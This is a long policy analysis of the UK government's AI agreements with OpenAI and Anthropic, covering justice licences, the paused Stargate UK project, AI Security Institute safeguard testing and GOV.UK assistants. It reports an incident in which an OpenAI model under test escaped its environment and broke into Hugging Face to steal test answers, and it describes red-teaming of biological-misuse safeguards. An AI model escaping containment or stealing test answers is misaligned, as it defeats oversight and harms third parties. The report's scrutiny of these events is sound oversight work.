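Justice Transcribe spread much faster than ChatGPT. On 20 October 2025 a minister told Parliament that the ministry was piloting transcription in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, and that the findings would inform decisions on wider use (Richards (2025), in *Probation*). Lammy announced wider use three days later, which suggests that the decision didn't wait for a full evaluation. The tool launched nationally in April 2026 (UK government, *Prisons and probation*), and by September more than 12,000 officers had it. The ministry had still not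 finished its entry for Justice Transcribe under the government's standard for publishing how such algorithms work.

### ChatGPT after the first year

ChatGPT seems to have become a specialist tool at the ministry. The ministry bought it as a "foundational" tool with capacity for 10,000 users, but a year later it applied that term to Copilot Chat, which all staff have. It now describes ChatGPT Enterprise as a complement for complex reasoning, research, coding and technical work, and says "ongoing evaluations" will inform decisions about further deployment.

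The ministry has not reported how many people use ChatGPT or how much time it saves them. The first year of the contract ended on 30 September 2026, and there seems to have been no announcement of a renewal or more licences.

The ministry also did not need these licences to keep its main promise on AI assistants. In its July 2025 plan, it promised to give every employee one by December (Dunton (2025), in *'AI for all': MoJ launches AI action plan for civil servants*). On 20 October, three days before Lammy's announcement, a minister reported that all staff already had access to one (Richards (2025), in *Administration of Justice*).

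### Did the memorandum lead to the agreement?

The Ministry of Justice's agreement was an ordinary purchase through a reseller. But OpenAI began its October announcement with the memorandum and introduced the ministry's agreement as "building on this momentum". City AM called the agreement part of the broader deal from earlier in the year, and Computer Weekly called it a memorandum of understanding.

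OpenAI's version has some merit. The memorandum listed justice as a possible area for joint work, and three months later the Ministry of Justice was deploying OpenAI's product. The memorandum's wording is loose enough to cover that deployment.

But almost any sale to a government department would have fitted too, and the ministry's documents suggest that the deployment had a different origin. Claw Times, reporting on the Guardian's story, wrote that the deployment appeared to belong to the AI Action Plan for Justice. The ministry had set up its AI unit, under a chief AI officer, by January 2025 (Dakin (2025), in *Ministry of Justice*). The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025), published ten days after the memorandum, describes the rollout of AI as "already underway" and the initial funding as secured. The ministry's October press release mentions that plan but not the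 memorandum.

OpenAI's announcement is less firm than its opening suggests. The company wrote that the agreement "supports" the ministry's plan, and at the end it listed new public sector partnerships separately from its "ongoing work through the MOU".

The ministry would very probably have bought the licences without the memorandum, since it already had the pilot, the plan and the money. The memorandum may have helped in ways that are hard to trace, for instance by getting ministers interested or by encouraging OpenAI to offer UK storage sooner. Unless DSIT can show that it did, the purchase is weak evidence that the memorandum achieved anything.

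## Stargate UK, the planned data centre project

The infrastructure part of the memorandum led to a project within eight weeks. On 16 September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a plan to run its models on chips in British data centres. Its partners were Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and Nscale, a London-based company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) presented the project as a follow-up to the memorandum. The connection is more convincing than it was for the Ministry of Justice's licences, because the memorandum mentioned exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones and the only site the companies named was due to become part of one.

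OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, apparently without having rented any of the chips.

### What the companies announced

OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, potentially rising to 31,000 over time. Offtake, an energy industry term for buying what a plant produces, here meant renting computing power from Nscale, so OpenAI had promised only to consider becoming a customer. It set no minimum number of chips and no date for reaching 31,000. It never disclosed how much it would invest, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026).

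Nscale (2025) wrote that it and Microsoft had "entered a commitment" on a supercomputer in Essex, while OpenAI would "explore" Stargate UK. But in the same announcement, Nscale advertised an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 chips. The total consisted of 23,040 for the Microsoft project, 4,600 for an Nvidia cloud service and all 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually want. More than half of it therefore depended on OpenAI, which hadn't agreed to rent anything.

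The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park, a business park near Newcastle, and said there would be others in the UK. The £10 billion data centre planned at Blyth, further up the coast, is a separate project by QTS, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, according to Prolific North's *'There is still a strong plan for the AI Growth Zone'*, though some reports listed Blyth as a Stargate UK site. Place North East reported that the QTS project continued after OpenAI's pause.

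The first 8,000 chips would have had to go into existing buildings, because there was too little time to build a new data centre. The Next Web estimated that construction takes 18 to 24 months, and the first quarter of 2026 ended less than seven months after the announcement.

Nscale planned 50 megawatts for the 23,040 chips in Essex. At that rate, 8,000 chips would need about 17 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 67. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reported that Cobalt Park already had about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity, though other customers were presumably using some of it. The first stage might just have fitted, but the full project would have needed a large expansion there or several more sites. When OpenAI announced the pause, nobody had applied for planning permission to add data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, and no construction was under way.

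OpenAI said the chips were for uses "where jurisdiction matters", and listed critical public services, regulated industries such as finance, research projects and national security. The chips would have filled a gap in the Ministry of Justice's arrangement by letting OpenAI process officials' requests in Britain as well as store their conversations there. American courts could still have ordered OpenAI to hand over the data.

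### The Tech Prosperity Deal and the £31 billion

The companies timed the announcement for President Trump's state visit, during which the UK and US governments agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal. This was another memorandum of understanding, covering AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. The UK government said American technology companies were backing it with more than £31 billion of investment, and described Stargate UK as a "major deal" between Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI.

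Most of the £31 billion had nothing to do with OpenAI. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of it over four years, under a plan separate from Stargate UK, according to Fortune (2025). *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, from the defence think tank RUSI, also lists £11 billion from Nvidia and £5 billion from Google. Those three pledges add up to £38 billion, more than the total, so some spending is probably counted under two companies, for example when Microsoft pays for a data centre that uses Nvidia chips. OpenAI never gave a figure, so its pause did not remove any identifiable sum from the total.

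### From "progress" to a pause

In March 2026, when the lack of trials became public, DSIT was still citing Stargate UK as progress. OpenAI had "nothing to share" about the project's timing, although the quarter in which it was supposed to explore renting the first chips was almost over.

An MP asked what due diligence DSIT did before it announced Nscale's proposed $2.5 billion investment in the UK. In an answer of 27 March, published in Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026), Narayan described no checks and wrote that delivery plans were "for the lead private sector investor to confirm". This division of responsibility is harder to defend when the government has included the project in its own press release than it would be for a purely private project, where it is reasonable.

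Thirteen days later OpenAI announced the pause. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), it said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK" and go ahead under "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". Verdict reported that OpenAI had not gone through with leasing the chips.

OpenAI also told CNBC that it was delivering on its commitments under the memorandum "to adopt frontier AI in UK public services" (quoted in Capacity's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK, citing energy costs and regulation*, 2026). But the memorandum contains no such commitment, and DSIT had run no trials under it. OpenAI may have been thinking of the Ministry of Justice.

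DSIT and OpenAI arguably still kept the memorandum's infrastructure promise, because Stargate UK was a "potential route" that OpenAI did not have to take.

### Electricity and copyright

British industrial electricity cost almost 50% more in 2025 than in France and Germany, and four times as much as in the United States, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Pauses Plans for Stargate UK*. The government was planning a scheme to cut the bills of about 7,000 energy-intensive firms by up to 25% from 2027. A data centre that qualified for the full discount would still pay three times the American price. Ministers had also promised targeted price support in AI Growth Zones.

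Electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, which weakens this explanation. Narayan wrote in an answer on Parallel Parliament on 21 April that there had been "no change to energy pricing or the regulatory environment" since the government announced the North East zone.

That argument is good but slightly overstated. Quinn reported that the conflict in Iran was raising global energy prices and would probably push British costs higher, so the outlook had changed even if government policy had not. Expectations about copyright had changed too. The government had originally favoured an exemption that would let AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and in late March, about two weeks before the pause, ministers backed down to an interim position without the exemption.

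OpenAI's published statement mentions only "regulation", which Computer Weekly and The Next Web both took to mean mainly copyright. If so, regulation is the weaker of the two reasons. Copyright rules chiefly affect where and how a company trains its models, and OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run them. The Next Web argued that having a data centre in Britain could still expose OpenAI to legal claims it would not face in America. That is possible, but OpenAI already sells ChatGPT in Britain, and a strict enough law could apply to it there regardless of who owned the chips. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because copyright raises similar problems elsewhere in Europe. He found energy costs and overstretched investment plans more believable.

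### Spending before a stock market listing

Bloomberg reported the pause as part of OpenAI's effort to rein in spending before it sold shares to the public. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of IT for the UK government, told Computer Weekly that the listing made caution unsurprising. He also suggested that the pause might be a way to press ministers for more support. OpenAI had a motive to do this, since citing energy and regulation as reasons for the pause left it to the government to act next.

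Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for DSIT in the House of Lords, attributed the pause to a "wider recalibration" of OpenAI's global programme rather than to British conditions. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Capital Investment* (2026), pointed to OpenAI's plan for a permanent London office that would double its staff there. The government was less dismissive about energy by June, when Narayan called prices "a critical factor" in the cost of running AI infrastructure, though one of several.

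OpenAI was also changing its plans outside the UK. In March, OpenAI and Oracle dropped plans to expand their flagship data centre in Abilene, Texas, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI also closed its video app to concentrate on coding and business customers, and Semafor treated the British pause as part of the same change in strategy.

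OpenAI also passed up a site in Norway with the same supplier and cheaper power. It had been negotiating with Nscale for computing power in Narvik, at a site the companies had marketed as Stargate Norway, but never concluded an agreement. Six days after the British pause, Microsoft took the capacity instead, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported. The site was attractive enough for Microsoft to rent 30,000 more chips there. Industrial electricity in Norway costs less than a quarter of the British price, so high energy costs cannot explain OpenAI's decision there, and they are less convincing as the whole explanation for the British pause.

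But OpenAI was still expanding in the United States. At the end of April it said it had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts of computing capacity there, a goal it had originally set for 2029 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026)). Even with all 31,000 chips, Stargate UK would have had less than 1% of that capacity. Pausing it would have saved little by OpenAI's standards, and the company had just raised $122 billion.

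The most likely explanation combines the two. OpenAI was concentrating on large American sites and had become more selective about projects elsewhere, and British electricity prices made the UK project easy to postpone. Cheaper power might have improved the project's chances, but the Norwegian case suggests it would not have been enough.

### Nscale's supercomputer in Essex

Press reports often treat Stargate UK and the supercomputer that Nscale planned to build for Microsoft in Loughton, Essex, as one project. Nscale announced both on the same day but described them as separate projects. The chips for the Loughton supercomputer were for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Nscale expected to receive them in the first quarter of 2027.

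The Guardian investigated the Loughton project and found that the site was a scaffolding yard with no evidence of construction, which raises doubts about Nscale's ability to deliver on time. In July 2026 the newspaper reported separately that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key Stargate UK site before the announcement. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) covers both findings. The missing visit is fairly mild evidence about how seriously OpenAI had considered the British project, since a company that only means to rent chips may not inspect the building until it is ready to sign.

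Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* reported that some observers thought Nscale's delays had contributed to OpenAI's decision. The delays may have contributed, since a customer would reasonably worry about a young supplier that was behind on its largest British project, but OpenAI did not give them as a reason.

The problems at Loughton got worse in the autumn, when Nscale faced years of delay because the grid could not supply enough power, according to Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay*. Microsoft, the planned main tenant, pulled out later in October. The date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s, but Nscale said it remained committed to the site (Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

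This lends some support to OpenAI's complaint about British conditions, although OpenAI had complained about the price of electricity, and Loughton's problem was obtaining a supply. The Next Web reported that requests for grid connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, including an estimated 75 gigawatts for data centres. A connection takes three to eight years. Any expansion of Stargate UK to 31,000 chips might have joined the same queue.

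### The project at the end of 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have restarted or formally cancelled Stargate UK, and it has set no date for a decision. In April Narayan told MPs that Cobalt Park was talking to "a number of alternative offtake customers", so the site may get a data centre without OpenAI. That would help the Growth Zone, but it would not necessarily give public bodies a way to run OpenAI's models in Britain.

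The Tech Prosperity Deal is also unfinished. It stalled within months because the US objected to British rules on food imports and online safety, and to the Digital Services Tax, a 2% levy on the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that talks had restarted by February 2026, but that the arguments over the tax and online safety continued. In August Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss the tax.

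Stargate UK has no obvious role in these talks. Kirkwood mentioned OpenAI's withdrawal as an example of companies abandoning pledges linked to the deal. The pledges accompanied the agreement between the governments but were never terms of it, so completing the deal would not oblige OpenAI to return. British concessions on tax or online safety would not necessarily bring the cheaper electricity or more favourable regulation that OpenAI said it was waiting for.

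## OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute

DSIT had more to report on the third part of the memorandum, which covers exchanging technical information. The AI Security Institute's testing of OpenAI's products is fairly well documented, but it began before the memorandum. It also depends on OpenAI's consent and, as became clear in autumn 2026, the consent of the US government.

The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studies what the most advanced AI models can do and how people might misuse them. It cannot fine a developer or block a release. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for its work with companies: to help governments understand the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Much of this work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious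 does.

### What OpenAI lets the institute test

The best-documented case concerns OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of its models. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began testing these safeguards in May 2025. The tests covered ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user, and GPT-5, the company's next main model. Testing of both began before their public release, which was in July for ChatGPT Agent and August for GPT-5.

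OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and versions of its models with some protections removed. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI switched off some defences during the tests, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could examine the others separately. No attacker would have had this much help, so some of the weaknesses the testers found would have been very hard for anyone else to find.

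The testers looked for ways past the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters. OpenAI wrote that "some" reports led to each kind of change, which leaves open whether it fixed every reported flaw. The post also describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within one business day, but American testers found those.

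According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. An attacker could apparently still get past all of them, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker.

Outsiders can't check this verdict. The institute confirmed that it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, but its post is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. The fullest public account of the test was therefore written by OpenAI, whose product was being tested. The institute could have objected to OpenAI's post but welcomed it, so the account is probably accurate, though a company is unlikely to dwell on weaknesses it has not fixed.

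There is less public information about the work since then. In March 2026, Narayan cited as progress "dozens" of fixes by OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but did not say how many were OpenAI's or how serious the problems were.

OpenAI also supports the institute's Alignment Project, an international research project on keeping advanced AI reliable and controllable. In Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI says that the project complements its internal work and that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

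### What the memorandum added

The biological misuse tests were in their third month when DSIT and OpenAI signed the memorandum. The institute's relationship with OpenAI predates the tests. When the institute's American counterpart reached its first agreement with OpenAI, under the Biden administration, it planned to give the company safety feedback "in close collaboration" with the British institute, according to NIST, the US standards agency. OpenAI's account of the tests, published less than eight weeks after the signing, does not mention the memorandum.

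The information-sharing programme is the only new element in this part of the memorandum. Neither side appears to have announced it, and Narayan did not mention it in the March 2026 answer on deliverables.

The programme could exist without publicity, since a government has good reasons not to disclose what it knows about weaknesses in widely used software. Officials may also regard the testing as the programme, because OpenAI shares a lot of confidential information during it. In that case, the memorandum only renamed work that was already under way.

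OpenAI's participation in the Alignment Project is more likely to have resulted from the memorandum, which listed "exploring safety research collaborations" among the possibilities. However, Microsoft joined the same coalition without signing the memorandum, so OpenAI presumably could have too.

The memorandum may have helped a little by putting Altman's name to the cooperation, which could make it easier for OpenAI's staff to justify time spent on it. Its undertakings on public services and infrastructure are between OpenAI and DSIT, while those on technical information are between OpenAI and "the UK government". DSIT's break-up in July 2026 therefore caused less doubt about who was responsible for the technical information undertakings, especially as the institute moved to the Cabinet Office as a working organisation.

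### The July 2026 incident and the committee's letter

The incident that Chi Onwurah raised with Narayan in September 2026 began as a test of an OpenAI model's hacking ability. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* that OpenAI's engineers had deliberately turned off the model's guardrails. The model found a hidden flaw, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. The institute started studying the incident and whether something similar could happen at other developers. The government said the institute was still working with OpenAI.

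The incident showed a limit of pre-release testing. The institute examines the systems that a developer offers it, but this model escaped during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Even full access to every finished model might not have let the institute foresee the problem.

In her letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked what the incident meant for the UK's approach to AI safety, and whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked how confident ministers were in the developers' own safety tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". The rest of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan and had taken a job with Anthropic while remaining chair of the research funding body.

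Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. No reply appears to have been published, but Narayan addressed some of her questions in a statement to Parliament three days after the letter.

In the statement *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute. All had happened during testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan wrote that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". The government was spending £115 million on two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It would also consider whether to strengthen its cyber security guidance. Narayan announced no new legal duties for AI developers and did not say whether voluntary commitments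 were enough.

The point about good practice can also support the case for regulation, although it is meant to reassure. If well-known precautions would have prevented the incidents, some of the world's best-resourced AI developers had failed to take them voluntarily. The institute had failed too, which makes it harder to argue that its supervision makes developers safe. After its own incident, the institute stopped the relevant work, published an investigation and began tightening its controls.

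On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference, Narayan sounded less open to legislation, refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". One of Narayan's reasons was that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), said this overstated the law, since copyright owners generally have to sue to enforce their rights. In any case, a restriction on training models in Britain does not help the institute test models that OpenAI trains elsewhere.

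### The American request to withhold models

On 24 September, the day after Narayan's letter to Byrne, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

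Anthropic had already withheld one model from the institute. What OpenAI did is less clear because the company declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had released on 22 September. By the time of Politico's report, the institute could have used both models as an ordinary customer. But if it had no access before their release, it had lost the chance to get weaknesses fixed before the public was exposed to them.

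Some reports called the request an order or a ban, though the difference may not have mattered much to the companies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that depends on such a government's goodwill would hesitate to refuse its requests.

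Britain had no agreement it could enforce, and OpenAI had not promised in its memorandum with the UK government to provide any model before release. The UK and US governments had also agreed in 2025 to advance the partnership between their AI institutes, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on the Tech Prosperity Deal. A year later, the US government was asking companies to withhold their models from the UK institute.

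The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position after private lobbying by Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could now give the institute early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration. The reversal allowed developers to share models but did not require them to.

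Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer, at least for Anthropic's models, since the company had held one back before Politico's story appeared. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and they want it to develop other work, such as setting standards for British firms that test AI.

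### Voluntary access or legal duties

The government declined to promise the institute legal powers just before it announced the memorandum. When an MP asked whether the institute would get them, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for DSIT on 18 July 2025 that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Narayan took the same position in April 2026, when asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities.

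Regulation at the point of use makes sense for an AI tool that reads medical scans, because a health regulator can judge whether the tool is safe for patients. It is less suited to a general model that could help with hacking or biological weapons, since the harm may come from someone no sector regulator supervises. It also would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, which happened before anyone outside OpenAI was using the model.

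The best argument for voluntary access is the quality of the help OpenAI gave the institute in 2025. The company built special configurations for the testers, met them nearly every week and let them examine unfinished safeguards. Parliament could require a company to hand over a model, but it would struggle to require this kind of help. OpenAI argues that continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before a release. If the testers could also punish the company, its lawyers would probably want to check everything it told them.

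However, a legal minimum need not end the voluntary work, and developers' consent has been unreliable for some time. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were already concerned in 2024 about reports that the institute could not get some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at the UK's AI summit in November 2023.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the fullest case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). It praised the institute's "invaluable work" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when the institute thinks a model is less safe than the company does. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of legal powers to obtain models and halt deployment.

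A power to obtain models probably would not have solved the problem in September 2026, when the objection came from Washington. OpenAI would have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with an American request, and it might have obeyed the law or delayed its British launch. The committee itself noted that most leading developers are based in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain has some leverage as one of OpenAI's largest markets, but the American government has more. OpenAI also argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that US federal authorities should lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

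A duty to report serious incidents looks easier to justify. It would cover escapes during internal tests, which pre-release access can miss, and it would not require OpenAI to send an unreleased model abroad. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident though Britain did not require it to, but a company has less reason to report an incident voluntarily when outsiders are unlikely to discover it. The duty might also add little work, since President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

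The government plans narrower changes to the law. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report, Narayan intended to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that companies running critical national infrastructure face tighter requirements to report AI-related breaches. If an AI agent hacked a power company, for instance, the company would have to report the breach, rather than the agent's developer.

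## The Anthropic agreement and the GOV.UK assistant

DSIT signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, five months before it signed a similar one with OpenAI. A pilot followed the Anthropic agreement. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build an assistant for GOV.UK, initially for people looking for work. By March the Government Digital Service (GDS) was piloting it.

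### A narrower memorandum

Peter Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. In it, they wrote that the two sides "are collaborating to explore" how AI could improve the way citizens reach government information and services online. The wording is no firmer than what DSIT later agreed with OpenAI, and this text also contains no pilot, date, budget or measure of success. Its closing clause is almost identical to the one in the OpenAI agreement, including the awkward phrase about procurement.

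The Anthropic agreement is much narrower in scope than the OpenAI one. The OpenAI agreement lists justice, defence, education technology and the private sector, with helping citizens navigate public services as one aim among several. The Anthropic agreement puts that aim first, followed by research with the AI Security Institute, and leaves everything else, such as AI for science and support for start-ups, to a section on possible future work. People mostly reach government online through GOV.UK, which DSIT ran through GDS, so DSIT could start a project there without persuading another department.

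For months there was little public sign of progress. In July 2025 an MP asked what progress DSIT had made with Anthropic since February. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, replied that the department had "continued to deepen its collaboration", but did not mention a pilot.

### A competition to work for free

DSIT was by then preparing a competition. It had announced the plan on 25 March 2025 in DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025), a notice inviting AI developers to a half-hour webinar. The project was to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks for people as well as answering their questions, and DSIT set out how it would apply "Scan, Pilot, Scale":

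- In the scan phase, already complete or nearly so, officials had talked to AI companies about what their systems could do and researched what users needed.
- The pilot, in 2025/26, would test whether agents could help people aged 16 to 34 with education, apprenticeships and careers.
- If that worked, DSIT would extend the service to everyone in 2026/27.

DSIT would be able to stop at "go/no-go gates" between and within the phases. It wanted companies that train their own language models, and said that consultancies and firms that install other companies' AI would need a partner to take part in the first tenders.

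By August the timetable had slipped. In the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, ministers said national rollout could begin in late 2027. They asked AI labs to lend specialists for six to twelve months to build a prototype, which the government would own. Two days later, on 18 August, DSIT opened the competition with *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025). The tool would work inside the GOV.UK app and deal first with "(re)entering the workforce". Companies had until noon on 12 September to bid for a contract expected to run from 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible six-month extension.

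DSIT put the contract's value at £0. In *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), the trade association techUK described a 12-month pro bono pilot with a "clear pathway to production deployment" and expected DSIT to pay other firms for supporting work such as testing and security.

DSIT did at least hold an open competition for the free work, although few companies could have entered it alone. The winner would still be well placed to get any paid contract that followed.

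Neither notice names Anthropic, but the customer, the first use and the staged method all match the project announced in January. Baroness Lloyd of Effra also cited the "National AI Tender for GOV.UK" when a peer asked about AI partnerships for GOV.UK. In March 2026 DSIT's procurement record for the Companion still contained only the two notices. Without an award notice, it is unclear how many companies bid, how DSIT scored them and what Anthropic signed.

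### What Anthropic agreed to build

The UK government's press release *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced the partnership on 27 January 2026, but was mostly about a group of AI fellows funded by Meta. Anthropic gave more detail, saying the assistant would offer career advice, help people get training, explain what support they could claim and direct them to the right service. It would also remember earlier conversations, so returning jobseekers would not have to explain everything again.

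A tool like this could build up a revealing record of someone's health, debts and employment history. Anthropic said users would control what the tool stored about them and could opt out at any time, and the government said nobody would have to use it. These controls are sensible, but they describe a product that the companies and officials had yet to finish.

Anthropic's engineers were to work alongside civil servants and developers at GDS so that the government could eventually maintain the system without them. In her answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026), Baroness Lloyd added that in such partnerships the government keeps the intellectual property to avoid lock-in and can leave through break clauses. Owning the code would do less to prevent lock-in if the assistant worked well with Claude but badly with other models. GDS would have to test that by swapping the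 model, as it had already done with another tool.

### The pilot's timing and results

In January the government expected the pilot to begin "later this year". Seven weeks later, on 16 March, Ian Murray, DSIT's minister for digital government, wrote that GDS was running the pilot and that it "will be concluding soon" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

A short pilot could have started and almost finished between the two statements. More likely, the statements used "pilot" in different senses. If Anthropic's specialists started on 1 October, as the tender anticipated, a six-month prototype would have been due around the end of March. Murray may have meant this development work, while the January press release may have referred to a later test with the public. In that case, few jobseekers, or none, may have used the assistant by March.

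The MP had asked how the pilot affected user satisfaction, call centre volumes and accuracy. Murray gave no figures for these or for the number of participants, and wrote that the pilot was "about learning and understanding the potential value of the technology". Murray said an evaluation would follow and the final reporting would consider accuracy and value, but did not say what level of accuracy or value would justify continuing. Baroness Lloyd had told peers in February that decisions to scale depended on "defined evaluation criteria".

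It is unclear what the evaluation found or whether the project passed its next gate. In mid-May GDS wrote that it would keep experimenting with agentic AI, but did not mention the jobseekers' assistant. The government can say that a pilot took place and which team ran it, but cannot say the same of the memorandum with OpenAI. The public statements contain no evidence on whether the assistant helped anyone find a job.

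### GOV.UK Chat, a different tool

Much more is known about GOV.UK Chat, which people easily confuse with the assistant. Both belong to GDS and use a Claude model, and DSIT's notice of March 2025 described the planned agent as a future version of GOV.UK Chat. But GOV.UK Chat answers questions from published guidance and cannot coach users on careers or act for them. GDS started work on it in 2023, well before the Anthropic memorandum, and built it with its own civil servants.

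GDS also did not need the memorandum to get Claude, which it used through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Earlier versions of the assistant had run on OpenAI's technology, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). One of them was almost certainly the GOV.UK chatbot for small businesses featured in publicity for OpenAI's memorandum in July 2025. By the end of October, ministers were telling Parliament that GDS was evaluating Claude. About three months after signing, OpenAI had apparently lost its place in one of the government's best-known AI projects because GDS tested several models and preferred another.

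The tool searches GOV.UK for passages close in meaning to the question, passes them to the model and instructs it to answer only from them, with links to the pages. One filter blocks inappropriate questions before they reach the model, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when GOV.UK doesn't contain a full answer, the tool gives a partial one and points to the nearest guidance.

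The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots, in which a total of 10,777 users asked 26,508 questions. It published the results in March 2026 in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*.

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670, over four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 question-and-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 questions |
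| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 usability tests with timed tasks; week-long diaries by 15 people | 144 people comparing answer speeds; 12 people observed |

GDS reported that 73% of app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages seem to come from the 45 survey responses, since 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those figures. With so few respondents, either figure could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the people who answered may not have been typical of the 641. Nearly 70% had found the 2023 prototype useful, so the difference is too small to show that users think the tool has improved.

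Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users accepted this, but were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS could show each answer while the model was still writing it, as most chatbots do, but it would first have to redesign some of its safety filters. In the pilots, the filters stopped all 508 attempts to trick the tool into saying something harmful or inappropriate.

### What 90% accuracy means

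Accuracy, the most important result, rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools marked the answers, and some of the automated checks used one language model to judge another's output. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed dealt with only part of a question, so the 10% judged inaccurate includes incomplete answers as well as false ones.

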